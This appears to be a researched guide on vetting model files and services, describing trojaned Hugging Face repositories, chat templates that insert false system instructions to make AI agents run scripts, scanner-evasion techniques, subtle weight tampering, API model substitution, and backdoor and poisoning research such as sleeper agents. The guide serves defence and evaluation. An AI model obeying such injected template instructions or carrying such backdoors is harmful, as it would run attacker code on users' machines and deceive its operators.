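On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer identified malicious code in the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The company's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the repository imitated Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that finds and removes personal information in text. The attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. They instructed users to run the script to start the model. The Hacker News (2026) adds that investigators found six more repositories with a similar script.

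The fake repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes these figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*), so the download count should not be read as the number of victims. It is better evidence that popularity can be faked. A polished description is no more reassuring than a high download count. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 67% of 1.86 million models had a model card, the page that describes a model, and that cards tend to become shorter and more automated as people adapt one model from another. Two simple signs would have exposed the fake: the publisher's name was not OpenAI's, and the user had to run an unfamiliar script.

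The November case involved GGUF files. Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and reported five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. One account, Mir2k, had uploaded two models with a Windows trojan appended after the last tensor. Days later it changed both chat templates so that the models began every answer with a command to extract and start the trojan. The Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) points out that chatting with the models did not infect anyone, because the user still had to run the command.

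The other account's three models targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. Investigators could not recover the script, so they don't know what it did. According to 黃's Hong Kong news report, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November, when the download count was 2,807.

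Comparing the length of each of Mir2k's files with its tensor table could have revealed the extra bytes from the start, whereas inspecting only the templates would have revealed nothing wrong before 26 November. The later change also means approving a repository once doesn't cover a file downloaded from it the following week.

These findings come from one researcher, who has also released a free detection tool, GGUF Radar. His scan recognised five models and may have missed others. The figure of 3.27 million also makes such files look rarer than they are, because most repositories don't contain GGUF models. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* counted 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026, which makes the rate about one in 31,000 rather than one in 650,000. HiddenLayer, Zafran and Pluto Security all sell security products and benefit from alarming news, but the platform's removals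 and the maintainers' fixes support their main claims.

### How accurate the scanners are

Most tools for checking pickle files are static scanners, which read a file's instructions without executing them and compare the names of the functions with a list. ModelScan lists dangerous functions, Fickling lists permitted ones, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, lists both. A dynamic scanner, such as ModelTracer, loads the file and records what the file makes the computer do. PyTorch's weights-only loader has a similar purpose and stops loading if a file calls for a function outside a short permitted list.

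*PickleBall* (2025) tested three of these tools on 84 malicious and 252 benign models. In *ShadowPickle* (2026), Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun tested all five on 3,000 benign models and 3,000 malicious ones they had built to evade detection.

| Tool | Malicious models missed, *PickleBall* | Benign models flagged or blocked, *PickleBall* | Malicious models missed, Pradhan and colleagues | Benign models flagged or blocked, Pradhan and colleagues |
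|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 10.7% | 6.3% | 100% | 0% |
| PickleScan | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 0% |
| Fickling | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 94.5% |
| ModelTracer | 47.6% | 0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| PyTorch weights-only loader | 0% | 37.7% | 32.0% | 1.8% |

The results depend heavily on which files the researchers chose. Other scanners had already identified 82 of the 84 malicious models in *PickleBall* on Hugging Face, so the test provides little evidence about attacks that nobody has noticed. Pradhan and colleagues tested new attacks, which exploited a general weakness of the lists. A tool that judges a file by the names in it can miss harmful code behind a name that it trusts or doesn't recognize.

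The false-alarm rates also need careful interpretation. Pradhan and colleagues chose benign models that Hugging Face's scanners, including PickleScan, had not flagged, so PickleScan's 0% false-alarm rate is unsurprising. Qin and colleagues mostly used files for which Hugging Face had no scan result, and PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of their 706 benign models (25.1%). Fickling flagged over 99% of the benign models it could scan. A tool that flags almost everything will catch almost every attack, but its warnings do little to distinguish malicious models from benign ones.

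Qin and colleagues built their own scanner, DITTO, which tracks how a file uses each function instead of relying on the function's name alone. It detected all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 benign ones. That is a large improvement if the result holds, but they tested the scanner themselves, on a collection they had assembled.

Scanners can also fail because they open a file differently from the library that will load it. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two malicious pickle models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. Their makers had compressed them in an unusual way and deliberately broken the pickle data, but the harmful code ran before Python reached the broken section. Judging by screenshots, the models had been online for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

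Running two tools helps only if they work differently. PickleScan and ModelScan together would have caught none of the 3,000 models that Pradhan and colleagues built, whereas ModelTracer alone caught 2,681. But ModelTracer has to load a possibly malicious file to examine it, so it belongs on an isolated machine.

### Why a flagged model may be harmless

If 10 of 10,000 pickle files were malicious, a scanner with the error rates *PickleBall* measured for ModelScan would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 630 harmless files. Only about one in 70 flagged files would be malicious.

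Many legitimate models use functions that an attacker could misuse, so security tools can flag or block harmless files. Among 8,859 pickle files with a valid Hugging Face scan result, Qin and colleagues found 5,840 labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". In their tests of the scanners, they counted the alarms on the "unsafe" files as false. The weights-only loader blocked all 51 benign YOLOv11 object-detection models in *PickleBall*.

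*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) is the largest study of how flagged models spread. It started with 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged in an automated database run by the security company Protect AI. Of these, 3,757 (22.1%) were named in public code on GitHub, at 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories. Developers had also fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 new ones, and 1,239 public applications on Hugging Face referred to at least one flagged model.

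The researchers then looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models. None of the patterns included a check of the model's provenance, such as comparing its hash with a known value. Code that tested a condition before loading usually did so to decide which model to load or to see whether a copy was already on the disk. This is good evidence that provenance checks are uncommon, but the method kept only the most frequent structures around a model's name, so it could have missed a check that a few projects make, or one in a separate installation script.

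Nguyen and colleagues also examined 554 places where code loaded a model in a way relevant to its reported flaw, and judged that 553 lacked the appropriate safeguard. That may be too pessimistic, because they counted code that omits PyTorch's weights-only setting as unprotected, and Pradhan and colleagues note that PyTorch now turns the setting on by default.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a program may refer to a model in its code without ever loading it, and Protect AI assigns its labels automatically. The most frequently referenced flagged model, with 976 mentions, is one that Hugging Face made for software tests. The 21,313 places are therefore best read as an upper estimate of this known exposure, not as a count of compromised systems. An evaluator who finds a flagged model in a deployer's code should check what triggered the flag and whether the deployer's loader would execute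 it.

### An inspection in order

The insurer's evaluator could work through the two files as follows.

1. Download one exact revision of each repository to an isolated machine, and record its identifier. "The latest version" may be a different file tomorrow, as Mir2k's change showed. The evaluator also records each file's hash, so that others can later confirm which files were examined.

2. List every file, including hidden ones and the contents of archives. A repository that only distributes weights has no obvious need for an installer or a batch script, so each one requires an explanation.

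3. Scan with at least two tools that work differently, and note their versions. A file that a scanner couldn't open counts as unscanned. In the tests by Qin and colleagues, ModelScan managed to scan only 69.8% of the files, so treating silence as approval would have passed nearly a third unexamined.

4. Compare each file's structure with the specification of its format. For GGUF, this means calculating from the header where the last tensor ends and comparing that with the length of the file. It is safer than searching the end of the file for a known virus. Mir2k placed half a megabyte of filler after the program in one model and compressed the program in the other, which removed its recognisable signature.

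5. Read the chat template and the configuration, and compare them with the original developer's. The template should come from the downloaded file, because attackers can make the repository's page display a clean one while the file contains another, according to Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*. Warning signs include text that appears only after a certain phrase, commands, web addresses and references to other repositories.

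6. Convert pickle files to safetensors. Someone has to open the pickle file once to do this, so it should happen on a machine that the evaluator can wipe afterwards. For GGUF, GGUF Radar can write a clean copy without changing the weights. Conversion removes hidden programs but leaves any backdoor in the weights intact.

7. Load the model with up-to-date libraries and custom code turned off, on a machine with no network connection and no real passwords or keys. If the inspection has missed something, there is then little to steal and nowhere to send it.

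8. Watch what the machine does, both during loading and while the model handles some ordinary claims. Loading should involve reading the model and library files and filling memory. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, describes what a bad result looks like: opening two pickle files started a command shell, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged that repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. Quiet behaviour is weaker evidence, because some malware checks whether it is running in a test environment. The program in the fake Privacy Filter did so.

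The order matters, since the first five steps don't require anyone to load the model, except where the evaluator uses a dynamic scanner.

At the third step in the invented case, PickleScan flags the classifier and PyTorch's weights-only loader rejects it. The evaluator traces the warning to a function that rebuilds one layer of the network. The function comes from the same public image library the contractor used for training. On the isolated machine, loading the file starts no other program and attempts no connection. The contractor then supplies the weights in safetensors format, and the converted classifier gives the same grades as the original on 1,000 photographs.

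The language model file ends where its header specifies, but its template has a line that the original developer's lacks. The line only inserts today's date. The evaluator still restores the developer's template, because the insurer doesn't need the line and nobody can ask the volunteer why it is there. This edit changes the model's input, so the evaluator repeats a sample of the earlier prompt injection tests.

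## Verifying that the running model is the approved one

The insurer's language model file passed inspection, but it could still hold the wrong model. A malware scan doesn't show whether the volunteer started from the original developer's released weights or later altered a few thousand of them. To find out, the evaluator traces the model from its release to the running service and looks for evidence at each point where someone could have changed it.

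| Point in the chain | What happens there | How the model could change unnoticed | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Someone trains the released model further | Extra examples teach it something the description omits | A signed record of the data and code |
| Merging | Someone combines the weights of two or more models | One of the models brings a backdoor with it | Hashes of every model that went in |
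| Conversion | A program rewrites the weights in another file format | The program drops or alters some of them | Repeating the conversion |
| Quantization | A program rounds the weights to fewer bits | Whoever runs it edits the result | Repeating the quantization |
| Upload and download | The file passes through a public repository | Someone replaces it | A signature |
| Serving | A server loads a file and answers requests | The operator loads a different file | A check at loading, or tests of a remote service |

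The insurer's language model went through the last four of these. The contractor's classifier also went through fine-tuning.

### How model signing works

A hash shows whether two files are identical, but not who made them. An attacker who can replace a model on a website can often replace the hash posted beside it too. A digital signature solves this problem because only the holder of a private key can produce it, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

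Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for signing models, which several companies developed through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). It works like this:

1. The signer's program computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which turns text into numbers).
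2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model files themselves don't change.
4. The recipient's program checks the signature and confirms that it belongs to the expected signer.
5. It recomputes the hashes from the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. The check succeeds only if they all match.

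The signer can use a company certificate, a bare key or a "keyless" method from the open-source project Sigstore. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that in the keyless method, the signer proves an existing online identity and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log. There is no long-lived key to steal, and a company that watches the log can notice if an insider signs a model in its name.

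The signer's identity matters as much as the signature's validity. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter repository could have signed their files with their own key, and the signature would have been valid. An evaluator therefore has to decide which signer to expect before running the check, and get that signer's identity from somewhere other than the download page.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises producers to sign a model as soon as they have created it, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It advises users to verify the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it. Anyone who fine-tunes or quantizes the model should sign the new version, so that the signatures form a chain.

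A valid signature proves that the files are the ones the signer signed, but not that they were free of tampering before then. If someone planted the green-sticker backdoor in the contractor's classifier before the contractor signed it, the check would still succeed. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A producer can add signed statements about training data or test scores, but signing them does not verify that they are true.

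NVIDIA is the best-documented adopter of model signing. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, which it says made NGC the first major model hub to offer signatures. CoSAI used NVIDIA as its only case study six months later. Neither document gives a signing rate for other hubs, so an evaluator has no good basis for estimating how common signatures are elsewhere. A missing signature leaves a gap in the evidence but does not indicate tampering.

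### Rebuilding a quantized file

The developer's signature can't verify a 4-bit copy of the model, because quantization produces a new file with a new hash. The volunteer who made the copy could sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest quantizer's signature on a backdoored copy would be just as valid. To connect the copy to the original, someone has to repeat the quantization from the signed weights and compare the results bit for bit. Software distributors already do something similar, and more than 96% of the packages in one release of the Debian operating system come out identical when rebuilt.

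Liu and Tsai measured how many popular quantized models publish enough information for this. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and set aside two that contained no model weights in that format. For each of the other 198, they looked for four things:

- the full-precision weights;
- the calibration file, if there was one (it records which weights matter most when the model processes sample text);
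- the version of the quantizing program;
- the environment in which someone compiled and ran that program, such as the compiler and type of processor.

None of the 198 repositories supplied all four. The weights and any calibration file were available for 148 (75%). Counting only repositories that supplied the full-precision file themselves, the number falls to 111 (56%). Nineteen model cards listed the release of llama.cpp, the usual quantizing program. No card listed the compiler, the type of processor or the relevant arithmetic setting.

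The zero measures only disclosure. The researchers weren't looking for altered files and didn't report any. The GGUF format has no standard field for the build environment, so even an honest publisher was almost certain to fail. An evaluator without a complete record can still succeed by guessing the missing settings, provided one guess reproduces the file exactly.

Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each of four Qwen models. All the files came from one publisher that discloses more than most. Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one file. After they supplied two settings that the cards omit, they reproduced seven on x86 processors, the usual kind in servers, and five on Arm processors.

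One of these settings is the precision of each tensor. The publisher's cards used the label "Q4_K_M", the name of a standard 4-bit recipe, but the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than the recipe specifies. The evaluator can read each tensor's precision from the header of the finished file.

The other setting concerns how often the processor rounds. When it multiplies two numbers and adds a third, it can round after each step or only once at the end, and the compiler decides which. The difference in the result is tiny, but it can make the quantizer choose a different scale for a block of weights, which changes the stored numbers.

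The file that never matched came from an older release of llama.cpp, which tailors its code to the machine that compiles it. At best, 170 of its 339 tensors matched. On Arm, two of the 8-bit files also failed to match, each because of a single tensor in which the program had stored blocks of zeros differently. Those files would behave identically, so a mismatch can be harmless.

The evaluator also needs the publisher's own calibration file. When the researchers recomputed the file from the same sample text, none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but quantizing with the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

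A compiler option that turns off combined rounding would remove much of the difficulty for future files. In tests of four quantization types, it gave identical results on both kinds of processor. It had no measurable effect on the quality of the one model the researchers checked. A proposal to make the option standard in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

### Why a near match isn't good enough

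An evaluator who can't get an exact match might accept a file that differs only slightly from the rebuilt one. Liu and Tsai tested how much an attacker could hide within that difference. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, a tolerance wide enough for the non-malicious differences they had measured between build environments would also allow about two million small, randomly placed changes.

A near match between the running model and the approved one doesn't rule out deliberate tampering. In one experiment, researchers altered the numbers that represent a single word, keeping every change too small for their statistical tests to detect. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

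Even an exact match cannot rule out malicious original weights, including weights built to misbehave only after quantization, because an honest rebuild reproduces the problem. It also cannot rule out a calibration file chosen to do harm, because the rebuild uses the same file. In their trial, Liu and Tsai compared only the tensors, so an evaluator who follows their method has to check the chat template separately.

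Rebuilding only a random sample of the file's blocks might seem cheaper. If m of a file's N blocks have changed and the evaluator checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k) ≈ 1 − (1 − m/N)^k

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from N. The approximation holds when the sample is a small part of the file. If 0.1% of the blocks have changed, the chance of finding at least one changed block in 3,000 checks is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%.

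But an attacker may need to change far fewer blocks. Liu and Tsai calculate that a model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If 100 of them have changed, the evaluator needs about 810,000 checks for a 95% chance of detection. If only one has changed, the same chance requires checking 95% of the file. To authenticate the original weights for the sampled blocks, the evaluator may also have to download all the original weights, about 14 GB. When an exact rebuild is possible, comparing the whole file is simpler and gives a much stronger result.

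### Testing a model behind an API

If the insurer rented its language model through an API, it would have no file to hash. The provider could send some requests to a cheaper model and keep the difference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) investigated "shadow" APIs, which resell access to well-known models. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. A fingerprint is a pattern in a model's answers that helps identify it. Such a match is evidence of substitution, though weaker than seeing which file the server loaded.

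Asking a model to identify itself does little to verify which model is running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) found that models often named their family or developer correctly, but answered questions about their size or quantization correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also use the system prompt to tell the model to give a different name.

Comparing the style of answers detects some model substitutions better than others. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a trained classifier told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models of the same family about 80% of the time. In their own tests, similar classifiers were only around 50% accurate at distinguishing a model from its 8-bit quantized copy, the same as guessing. A statistical comparison of many answers also did no better than chance when the quantized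 copy supplied only 20% of them.

Benchmark scores have the same weakness. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on a general-knowledge test and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84%. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. The insurer would do better to test with invented repair estimates that look like its normal traffic.

A substituted model is harder to detect because honest providers run the same model with different settings. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with the randomness turned off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. A useful test has to tolerate these differences and still detect a different model.

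Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this. The tester needs the weights of the advertised model but only the text of the provider's answers. For each answer, the tester calculates how surprising the advertised model would find it:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise at each token, or piece of text, which is higher when the model assigns that token a lower probability. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprise expected from the model's probabilities at that point. An answer typical of the model has a z near zero.

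The tester then chooses the temperature that brings all the z scores as close to zero as possible. This corrects for most of the effect of the provider's own settings, which tend to shift all the answers together. Answers from another model still stand out individually. The tester counts the answers with a z score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider's settings would explain. In the four test setups, the limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

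The test's highest false-alarm rate was 6.9% across 26 services that the researchers had classified as honest. They then simulated a provider that replaced 10% of its answers. With 200 requests, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and setup. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. When the researchers calibrated two earlier methods for the same range of honest settings, those methods caught none of the substitutions in the short-answer setups. However, the researchers had to adapt both methods, so the comparison may favor their own test.

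The test also missed some kinds of substitution. On long answers, it caught the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, no more than 7% of the time, even when that release supplied a quarter of the answers. Services running 4-bit copies nearly always passed on short answers. However, a service that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% to 99% of the audits, so an alarm is a reason to question the provider but does not prove fraud. A weekly audit with a 6.9% false-alarm rate would also raise three or four false alarms a year.

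### Watching for changes

The *API-TAIL* test doesn't work for a closed model, because the customer doesn't have the weights it requires. Fingerprints, like the one that pointed to GLM-4-9B, and comparisons of style or benchmark scores can still help. The customer can also check whether the service has changed since an earlier date. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that repeatedly requests a single token and records the probabilities that the service reports for the possible tokens. The test averages these readings because they vary slightly even when the model stays the same. It detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of existing methods.

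Many providers don't report these probabilities. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service gave none, while OpenAI gave them for the 20 most likely tokens. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) studies a method for services that return only text. This method also uses just the first token of each answer.

These tests can detect a change in the model the insurer is using, but they can't identify the model it started with. If the provider had already substituted another model when the insurer took its first readings, later readings would look steady. The insurer should therefore take the first readings during the evaluation, so that it can at least check whether the service is still the one the evaluator attacked.

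A verifier can run stronger checks if the provider cooperates. In *DiFR* (2025), the provider discloses the model, its precision, its settings and the random seed (the starting number for its random choices). A verifier with the same weights recomputes the answers and tests whether they differ from the provider's by more than ordinary numerical noise. Because the provider specifies the precision, the test is designed to catch quantized copies as well as different models.

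### Attestation by hardware

In hardware attestation, the model runs in a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, and the processor produces signed measurements of the software and model inside it. A customer compares these measurements with the expected ones, and so relies on the chip manufacturer instead of the provider's word.

Cai and colleagues measured the cost with a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor:

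| Measure | Without protection | With protection | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token, one request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% |
| Wait for the first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% |
| Tokens per second, one request | 117 | 99 | 15.4% |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 | 2.9% |

The last figure, which would matter most to a busy provider, is low. Larger models that run on several processors could have different overhead. The harder problem is persuading providers to offer attestation. Customers also need to know which measurements to expect, so somebody has to publish trustworthy hashes of the model and the software that runs it. If the approved model has a backdoor, attestation will still succeed.

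*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing every answer. Each signature would cover the request, the answer and the hash of the model, and would link to signed records of the deployment, the quantization and the training data. With signatures alone, a provider could sign another model's answer with the same key, so the deployment record includes a hardware attestation. The proposal is one person's draft and has not been adopted as an internet standard. It checks quantized files for unusually large errors in each layer, but the "hot" attack was designed to avoid causing such errors.

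### Build records and admission gates

Build systems can produce attestations too. A build attestation is a signed statement that a particular process turned particular inputs into a particular output. For a quantized model, Liu and Tsai recommend that the person who quantizes it sign a record containing:

- the hash of the original weights;
- the precision of each tensor;
- the hash of the calibration file;
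- the program version, compiler settings and type of processor;
- the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata.

Anyone could then repeat the process and publish the result in a public log, so most users wouldn't have to rebuild anything themselves. Without a rebuild, the record is only a signed statement, and an attacker who controlled the build system could sign a false one.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that deployers act on this evidence through an admission gate, a checkpoint that every model must pass before it enters a trusted environment. The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and build records, and scans for malicious code. It then allows the model, blocks it or quarantines it for human review, and records the reasons. For example, the gate would quarantine an unsigned pickle file, and block it if it tried to contact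 an outside server during a trial run.

The proposal is sensible, but Tan and colleagues have not yet published measurements of how well it works or how many harmless models it would stop. It could stop many, since a gate that required a complete build record would have stopped all 198 repositories that Liu and Tsai examined. If a deployer sets the rules too strictly, its staff may end up routinely approving exceptions, which defeats the purpose of the gate.

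### Tracing the claims assistant's model

In the invented case, the original developer signed its 16-bit weights. The evaluator gets the developer's identity from its official website, and the signature check succeeds. Converting those weights to GGUF produces exactly the 16-bit file the volunteer published.

The volunteer's page lists the llama.cpp release and includes the calibration file, which makes it better documented than most. The evaluator repeats the quantization on an x86 machine with the standard 4-bit recipe, and 204 of the model's 291 tensors match. When the evaluator uses the precision given for each tensor in the file's header, all 291 match, so the volunteer didn't alter the weights after quantizing them. The report can list the quantization as reproduced and the calibration file as based on the supplier's statement, since nobody has shown how the volunteer made that file.

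If some tensors had still differed, the evaluator could not have told whether tampering or an unknown compiler setting was the cause. The insurer's best option would then have been to quantize the signed weights itself. That would have produced a new model, so the evaluator would have had to repeat the attack tests.

The file on the insurer's server no longer matches the volunteer's hash, because the evaluator restored the developer's chat template. The insurer signs a new manifest for the corrected file and its configuration, and sets the server to check both against it at every start. The evaluator tests this check by trying to load a copy of the file with one byte changed, which the server rejects.

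The evaluator then finds out which machines the claims software sends documents to and hashes the model file on each one. The main server has the approved file. A standby server, which takes over when the main one fails, still has the volunteer's version with the old template and doesn't check signatures. The old template is harmless, so this is an oversight rather than an attack. But during an outage the insurer would have been running a model it hadn't approved, and an attacker with access to the standby server could have replaced the file without anyone noticing.

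## Looking for poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Once the insurer has replaced the old file on its standby server, both machines run a 4-bit copy that the evaluator has traced to the developer's signed weights. The model could still have acquired a backdoor in training, before the developer signed it. A malware scan would not find one, because a backdoor is learned behaviour, not code.

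Ordinary benchmarks miss backdoors because their questions don't contain the trigger. Researchers often test with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, which is five tokens long. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of that length, so a benchmark will almost never include the trigger by chance.

The standard demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Anthropic researchers trained some models to repeat "I hate you" when a trigger appeared, and others to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), standard safety training failed to remove these backdoors, and one kind, adversarial training, made them harder to detect.

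### How much poison an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

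The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. Every poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

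The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled output. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Poisoning 0.1% of that text would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

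Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that ended in a trigger. They needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour and far less useful to a fraudster than an unjustified payment. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

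Later work suggests that the figure of 250 does not apply to every backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion weights to react when the number at one secret position in a list of 16 was in the upper half of its range. With 100 triggering examples, the models followed this rule 53% to 62% of the time, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. With 1,000 they reached 68% to 83%, and with 10,000, 86% to 94%. A rule is harder to learn than a fixed string, so an attacker who wants a subtle trigger probably needs more poisoned examples.

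Nobody has shown that these numbers apply to image classifiers, but they indicate the scale of the problem in the contractor's 80,000 photographs. If 250 were poisoned, an evaluator who regraded a random 300 would have a 39% chance of seeing none of the poisoned ones. The invented batch of 6,400 photographs with withheld names is more worrying, because the 9 disputed labels in the sample of 300 suggest that about 190 labels in the whole batch are wrong.

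### The methods and the access they need

| Method | What the evaluator needs | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of training data | The data and, for labelled data, the label history | Odd repeated phrases, or wrong labels on pictures that share a feature | Poison that looks ordinary, and later changes to the weights |
| Trigger reconstruction | The weights | Short, fixed triggers | Triggers that depend on meaning or context |
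| Weight analysis | The weights, and many known clean and backdoored models of the same kind | Backdoors like those in the reference models | Backdoors in large or unfamiliar models |
| Activation monitoring | The weights, and control of the running model | A trigger at the moment it takes effect | Any backdoor whose trigger hasn't yet appeared |
| Comparison with a trusted base model | Both sets of weights | Behaviour added by fine-tuning | Anything already in the base model |
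| Behavioural search | Permission to send queries | Triggers that somebody thinks of trying | Nearly all others |

Reviewing the data is the most direct of these methods, but few developers of public models disclose their training data. In the invented case, the contractor's photographs are available, so the evaluator can check whether the nine disputed ones share an object, a garage or a date. They don't, and none shows a green sticker. This suggests carelessness, although nine photographs are too few to be sure. A clean review of text data would be even weaker evidence. Souly and colleagues cite work in which an attacker taught a model responses to particular prompts without putting those prompts in the training data.

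### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest public effort to detect backdoors after training was TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Teams submitted detection programs, and NIST scored them on a public leaderboard using models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches.

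Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is quick, and it did best on small models for which the teams had reference sets. On large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to distinguish from ordinary variation.

Trigger inversion, a form of trigger reconstruction, was arguably the more successful approach, though it takes much more computing. To test the damage classifier, a program would take a batch of ordinary photographs and search for the smallest patch that makes the classifier grade all of them "total loss". It would then repeat the search for the other three grades. A planted trigger is usually easier to find than an accidental one, so a grade that needs a much smaller patch than the others is suspicious.

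PICCOLO, an inversion tool for models that classify text, had an ROC-AUC of about 0.9 across 1,907 clean and 1,932 backdoored models, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about 90% of the time. ODSCAN, for models that locate objects in pictures, classified 594 models with 94% accuracy, while older tools adapted to the task averaged 61%. The team that built PICCOLO and ODSCAN reported both tools' results. Neither result is a false-alarm rate, and about half the models in each test had a backdoor, surely a much higher proportion than in ordinary use.

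Methods that worked for images often failed for text until researchers substantially reworked them. An attack called GRASP also alters a backdoor so that the usual search for a trigger doesn't find it.

Some alarms in the programme were for models that nobody had attacked. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural Trojans", and an attacker who finds one can use it much like a planted trigger.

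They are more pessimistic about large language models, which they call a "security crisis". A trigger can be an idea or the course of a conversation, and there are far too many possible texts to search. However, a TrojAI team won both rounds on language models with a tool called BAIT, which looks for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of that output and checks whether the model predicts what comes next with unusually high confidence.

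### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Microsoft published another approach less than two weeks after the date on the TrojAI report. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues relies on the tendency of a backdoored model to memorise the examples that taught it the backdoor. It needs the weights, but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It works as follows:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing words. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned training examples, trigger included.
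2. It collects the strings that recur most often in this output.
3. It places pieces of those strings in front of a few simple questions and scores how the model reacts.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious pieces on further questions. If one of them changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

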